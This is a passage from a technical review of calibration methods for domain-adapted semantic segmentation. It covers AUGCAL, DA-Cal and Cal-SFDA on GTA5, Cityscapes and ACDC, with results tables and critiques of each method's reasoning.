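Researchers could separate the two explanations by fitting LTS on increasing numbers of images, once from GTA5 and once from Cityscapes, and testing each version on ACDC's night images.

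## Experiments that change the adaptation training itself

Changing how a network adapts can lower its calibration error without lowering its accuracy, at least on the shift from GTA5 to Cityscapes. AUGCAL does this with altered game frames and an extra loss, and DA-Cal does it by learning a temperature for every pixel during training. AUGCAL's results are mixed on whether the remaining errors become less confident, and nobody has reported confidence on errors for DA-Cal.

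### How AUGCAL works

Chattopadhyay and colleagues modify an existing adaptation method. They alter the game frames before training on them and add a calibration loss on the altered frames.

The default alteration, PASTA, treats a frame as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light to fine texture. It multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random number that averages 1. The number's standard deviation is 0.25 for the broadest patterns and about 9 for the finest, so texture changes far more than overall brightness. The patterns keep their positions, so the outlines of objects stay roughly in place and the original labels still fit.

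The calibration loss, called DCA, compares two averages over the pixels in a training batch:

calibration loss = | accuracy − mean confidence |

If a network labels 90 per cent of the altered pixels correctly with a mean confidence of 0.96, the loss is 0.06. Accuracy changes in jumps as labels flip, so it provides no gradient and the loss can only adjust confidence. Here it lowers the confidence of both correct and incorrect pixels.

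The adjustment is also weakest where confidence is highest. For a pixel with confidence p, a small change in the top class's raw score changes the confidence in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.60 but only 0.01 at 0.99. DCA alone would therefore do little to lower the confidence of a wrong prediction when that confidence is close to 1.

Opposite errors can also cancel in this loss, as they can within an ECE bin, for example overconfidence on road and underconfidence on riders.

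### What AUGCAL changes on Cityscapes

The table shows each measure before and after adding AUGCAL to networks adapted from GTA5. All methods include MIC, and ECE is a percentage averaged over images.

| Network | Adaptation | mIoU | ECE | ECE on wrong pixels | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAFormer | Entropy minimisation | 65.7 → 70.3 | 5.34 → 3.43 | 77.7 → 73.0 | 45.9 → 62.7 |
| DAFormer | HRDA | 75.6 → 75.9 | 2.86 → 2.45 | 81.9 → 79.1 | 68.9 → 70.4 |
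| DeepLabv2 | Entropy minimisation | 47.8 → 50.0 | 4.93 → 3.21 | 70.1 → 68.0 | 48.9 → 52.1 |
| DeepLabv2 | HRDA | 64.1 → 64.0 | 3.52 → 2.55 | 78.9 → 74.7 | 63.2 → 65.4 |

With entropy minimisation, some of the fall in ECE probably comes from higher accuracy. With HRDA, DeepLabv2's ECE fell by more than a quarter while its mIoU hardly changed, so AUGCAL most likely improved that network's confidence estimates directly.

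The 0.41-point improvement for DAFormer with HRDA could be chance, because these appear to be single training runs, and the standard deviation between two such runs was about 1.2 points in the earlier estimate from object recognition. Still, ECE fell in all four comparisons. It also fell on VisDA, where the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds and ECE for the Transformer went from 7.7 to 6.8 per cent with almost no change in accuracy.

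The results for confidence on errors are harder to interpret. With entropy minimisation on DAFormer, ECE on wrong pixels fell by almost 5 points, but mean confidence on errors stayed at 82.8 per cent. The two measures should match, as explained earlier, so one of them must be misleading about AUGCAL's effect. On DeepLabv2, both measures fell, with mean confidence on errors down by 1.5 points for entropy minimisation and 2.4 for HRDA.

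DAFormer with HRDA and AUGCAL, the most accurate network, still has a mean confidence of 88.3 per cent on its errors. A car that withheld labels with confidence below 80 per cent would therefore still keep at least 41 per cent of the wrong labels.

### The two parts of AUGCAL, separately and together

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also added each part on its own to entropy minimisation on DAFormer.

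| Training | mIoU | ECE on wrong pixels | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | 65.7 | 77.7 | 45.9 |
| With altered frames only | 67.6 | 77.6 | 48.1 |
| With the calibration loss only | 68.7 | 75.9 | 52.5 |
| With both | 70.3 | 73.0 | 62.7 |

Combining both parts improves accuracy by about the sum of their separate gains, but it improves PRR by 16.7 points, almost twice the 8.7-point sum of the separate PRR gains.

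One possible reason is that the calibration loss has little to correct on ordinary game frames, where Cygert and colleagues' standard network was already almost perfectly calibrated. Altered frames are harder, so a network probably makes more errors on them and is more overconfident, which gives the loss more to correct. Measuring the calibration loss on both kinds of frame would test this.

RandAugment, which applies a series of changes to contrast, brightness and sharpness, worked better than PASTA with entropy minimisation and reduced ECE to 2.34 per cent. But it lowered HRDA's mIoU from 75.6 to 74.1.

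Margin-based label smoothing penalises a network when its top score is too far above the others. Of the losses tested, it had the clearest effect on confident errors. It reduced HRDA's ECE on wrong pixels from 81.9 to 70.2 per cent, a much larger reduction than DCA's, but it also lowered mIoU by 4.4 points.

### Too much weight on calibration

The calibration loss normally has a weight of 1. The table shows the effect of other weights on DAFormer.

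| Weight | mIoU, entropy min. | ECE | ECE on wrong pixels | mIoU, HRDA | ECE | ECE on wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AUGCAL | 65.7 | 5.34 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 2.86 | 81.9 |
| 0.1 | 69.7 | 2.88 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 2.94 | 80.7 |
| 1 | 70.3 | 3.43 | 73.0 | 75.9 | 2.45 | 79.1 |
| 5 | 66.2 | 3.55 | 70.2 | 73.8 | 2.25 | 76.6 |
| 20 | 55.4 | 4.17 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 2.43 | 73.3 |
| 100 | 27.7 | 6.06 | 52.2 | 31.0 | 7.68 | 73.6 |

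Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend keeping the weight below 5. With HRDA, raising the weight from 1 to 20 barely changed ECE but lowered mIoU by 13.6 points, so anyone who looked only at ECE would miss the drop.

With entropy minimisation, ECE on wrong pixels was lowest at a weight of 100, where the network was nearly useless. If a network starts getting easy pixels wrong with low confidence, its average confidence on errors falls, so lower confidence on errors is an improvement only if accuracy does not fall too.

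These comparisons use Cityscapes labels, which a real adaptation project wouldn't have. Someone adapting to a new city would have to reuse the weight of 1 without knowing whether it suited the new images.

### How DA-Cal learns its temperatures

DA-Cal addresses the pseudo-labels themselves. Li and colleagues add a small network with three convolutional layers, which reads an image together with the segmentation network's raw scores and assigns a temperature to each pixel. Its output has the same form as that of local temperature scaling, but it learns while the segmentation network adapts. Each training round has four steps:

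1. The small network assigns temperatures to the teacher's scores for a source image and a target image. Dividing the scores by these temperatures gives "soft" labels, which keep a probability for every class.
2. A temporary copy of the student takes one training step on the soft labels.
3. The copy predicts labels for a mixed image, part source and part target. Its loss there shows how useful the training step was, and the small network's weights change to reduce that loss.
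4. The real student trains on the true source labels, the hard pseudo-labels and newly calculated soft labels.

With θ for the student's weights and ψ for the small network's, steps 2 and 3 are

θ′ = θ − α ∇_θ L_soft(θ, ψ)

ψ_new = ψ − β ∇_ψ L_mix(θ′)

where α and β are step sizes. The second gradient exists because θ′ depends on the temperatures. To save memory, the copy updates only its final layers.

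Suppose the pixel from the earlier temperature-scaling example is in a game frame and is really sidewalk. Its soft label gives road 0.94 at a temperature of 1 and 0.74 at a temperature of 2. Training on the label at a temperature of 2 harms the copy's predictions on similar sidewalk pixels less, so the small network should learn to raise the temperature there. If the pixel really is road, a lower temperature should work better.

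This works less well for target pixels, because only the source labels give reliable information about errors. For target pixels in the mixed image, the training labels are the network's own hard pseudo-labels. If the network labels a target sidewalk as road, lowering the temperature brings the soft label closer to that wrong pseudo-label, and the loss could then reward extra confidence in the error.

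To carry that information over to the target, Li and colleagues use the same small network for both domains and different halves of the source classes for the mixed images in steps 3 and 4. Using the same classes in both steps raised DAFormer's ECE from 5.8 to 6.4 per cent, so the separation helps a little.

They also trained a discriminator to identify the domain from the small network's features. Training the small network adversarially against the discriminator hardly changed the discriminator's loss, which they take as evidence that the temperatures don't depend on recognising the domain. The ECE measurements give some direct evidence that the temperatures are right for photographs, which the discriminator result doesn't establish.

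### Results with DA-Cal

The table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over classes, before and after adding DA-Cal to each adaptation method.

| Method | GTA5 to Cityscapes | SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | Cityscapes to ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACS | 22.9 → 9.7 | 27.3 → 15.3 | 32.5 → 18.7 |
| DAFormer | 12.6 → 5.8 | 18.7 → 9.5 | 22.8 → 12.2 |
| MIC | 10.4 → 4.6 | 16.7 → 8.2 | 18.9 → 10.6 |
| DiDA | 9.1 → 4.1 | 15.5 → 7.7 | 17.6 → 9.9 |

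DA-Cal lowered ECE by 42 to 58 per cent and gave a lower ECE than every post-training correction in the same paper. It also raised DAFormer's accuracy from 68.3 to 69.4 mIoU on GTA5-to-Cityscapes adaptation. Across DACS, DAFormer and MIC, the accuracy gains when adapting from the two synthetic datasets ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 points.

For ACDC, Li and colleagues report only calibration scores. DAFormer's remaining calibration error is 12.2 per cent, about the same as the uncorrected error on GTA5 to Cityscapes. They describe high calibration temperatures on distant structures and in areas affected by fog, snow and rain. They don't discuss night images separately, so DA-Cal's effect at night is unknown.

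DA-Cal may also have improved the ranking of errors. For DACS from GTA5, a single source temperature lowered the Brier score only from 0.57 to 0.54. DA-Cal lowered it to 0.33 while raising mIoU by only 1.6 points, which suggests that the network lowered its confidence mainly on doubtful pixels. PRR would show this more directly, but the paper doesn't report it.

The paper reports an NLL of 0.0913 and a Brier score of 0.39 for MIC with DA-Cal on ACDC. These can't both be right, because an average NLL that low implies a Brier score below 0.18. The decimal point in the NLL is probably in the wrong place.

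The extra training increased DAFormer's training time by 39 per cent, from 16.2 to 22.5 hours, and its memory use by 37 per cent. The lowest ECE, 5.8 per cent, also requires running the small network in the car.

A built-in version avoids that drawback. During training, it multiplies the segmentation network's scores by the temperature before calculating the loss, so the network learns to produce smaller scores. With a temperature of 2, for example, scores of 2, 0.5 and 0 are treated as 4, 1 and 0 in training. After training, the network's confidence is calculated from the smaller scores, which gives 0.74 instead of 0.94. This version reached 69.1 mIoU and an ECE of 6.0 per cent, nearly as good as the other version.

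The image input mattered. When the small network received only the raw scores, its ECE was 7.9 per cent, slightly worse than PseudoCal with per-pixel temperatures. This fits de Jorge and colleagues' finding that local temperature scaling worked better on ACDC with only the image than with only the scores.

AUGCAL and DA-Cal can't be ranked from these results because their ECE figures are averaged differently. AUGCAL lowered image-averaged ECE by 14 per cent for DAFormer with HRDA and MIC, while DA-Cal lowered class-averaged ECE by 56 per cent for MIC. AUGCAL's loss averages over all pixels, so road and building dominate it, and AUGCAL might lower class-averaged ECE by even less. Running both methods on the same network and reporting both averages would settle the question.

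### Soft labels instead of hard ones

Li and colleagues also compared different kinds of pseudo-label for DAFormer on GTA5 to Cityscapes.

| Pseudo-labels | mIoU | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 68.3 | 12.6 |
| Soft only | 61.3 | 8.6 |
| Soft with DA-Cal temperatures | 67.5 | 6.8 |
| Hard and soft | 68.6 | 10.5 |
| Hard and soft with DA-Cal temperatures | 69.4 | 5.8 |

The first two rows are some of the best evidence that hard pseudo-labels cause overconfidence. Switching to soft labels lowered mIoU by 7 points, which would normally make calibration worse, but ECE fell by almost a third. If the network was overconfident throughout, its confidence must have fallen more than its accuracy did.

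Better calibration also didn't guarantee better labels. With DA-Cal temperatures but no hard labels, ECE was almost half that of the ordinary network, but mIoU was 0.8 points lower. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and show examples, including the building and rider classes, where calibration improved but IoU fell.

### Does the drop in accuracy prove poor calibration?

Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the 7-point drop. They argue that soft and hard pseudo-labels would give the same expected loss if the network were perfectly calibrated. Since soft labels did much worse, they conclude that the network was not perfectly calibrated and consider this the main cause of the drop. The logic is valid, but the premise has two problems.

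The proof treats a hard label as a random draw from the true class probabilities. In practice, the method always picks the most likely class. Suppose the teacher and student both give a pixel probabilities of 0.70 for road and 0.30 for sidewalk, and these are exactly right. The soft-label loss is

−0.70 × log 0.70 − 0.30 × log 0.30 = 0.61

A label drawn at random would be road 70 per cent of the time and give the same average loss. But the actual hard label is always road, which gives a loss of −log 0.70 = 0.36, so the two losses differ even though the probabilities are perfect.

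The proof also assumes that a calibrated network outputs the correct probabilities for each image, which is a much stronger condition than calibration. For example, a network that gave every pixel the same probabilities, equal to how often each class occurs in the dataset, would be perfectly calibrated, but its soft labels would give a student no information about where the road is.

The poor results do suggest that some of the teacher's probabilities were wrong. If they had been correct for every pixel given its image, the teacher's soft labels would on average have trained the student as well as true labels. But the teacher may simply have been bad at telling classes apart.

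Another explanation, unrelated to calibration, is that soft labels could give a weaker training signal. In the example, the student already matches the soft label, so the gradient is zero and it learns nothing. The hard label still raises its confidence in road, which may help it separate the classes. Real gradients aren't exactly zero, because the teacher and student usually work from different versions of an image, but they could still be smaller with soft labels.

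DA-Cal may recover most of the lost accuracy by strengthening that signal. Its temperatures are low where predictions are reliable, which makes the soft labels there more like hard ones. Training on soft labels with one fixed temperature below 1 would be a useful control. If mIoU recovered but calibration did not improve, miscalibration would be a poor explanation for the drop.

None of this undermines the measured fall in ECE. DA-Cal updates its temperatures using the loss on the mixed images, and this can work even if the argument behind it is wrong.

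### How ECE can be lower than with target labels

In four of the twelve comparisons, DA-Cal had a lower ECE than the network trained on target labels. For DAFormer adapted from GTA5, DA-Cal's ECE was 5.8 per cent and the other network's was 6.3 per cent. This is possible without target labels because ECE compares each network's confidence only with its own accuracy. A network that is right 80 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.82 has a smaller calibration error than one that is right 95 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.99.

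Even without correction, the target-trained network beat DAFormer with DA-Cal on the two scores that also depend on accuracy, NLL (0.58 against 0.63) and the Brier score (0.23 against 0.26).

More surprisingly, DiDA with DA-Cal did slightly better than the target-trained network on all three scores. The comparison would be fairer if even a single temperature were fitted to the target-trained network on labelled target images.

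### Estimating calibration error without source images

Cal-SFDA, the source-free method by Wang and colleagues, is designed to use calibration at every stage. Training on the source data includes a differentiable version of ECE as an extra loss. On SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, the extra loss raised the unadapted network's mIoU from 35.1 to 37.2 and lowered its ECE from 20.9 to 18.7 per cent. As with AUGCAL, increasing the weight of the calibration loss reduced accuracy, and here it also raised ECE.

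A second network then learns to estimate a source image's ECE from the segmentation network's features. During adaptation, this network estimates the ECE of each target image, and the method multiplies the image's confidences by 1 minus that estimate to accept fewer pseudo-labels from poorly calibrated images. The estimates could be far off on photographs because the second network learned only from synthetic images.

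The published formula may do the opposite of what Wang and colleagues intend. It calculates each class's threshold from the reduced confidences but compares that threshold with the original confidences. If the threshold comes from a single image with an estimated ECE of 0.20, an original cut-off of 0.90 becomes 0.72, and more labels pass. The code may differ from the formula.

The full method raised mIoU from 37.4 to 48.1 on GTA5 to Cityscapes. In Wang and colleagues' ablation on SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, the adjusted thresholds seem to have helped calibration slightly, lowering ECE from 17.6 to 16.1 per cent. But ECE rose above 17.6 per cent when they added the last component, the symmetric loss described earlier.
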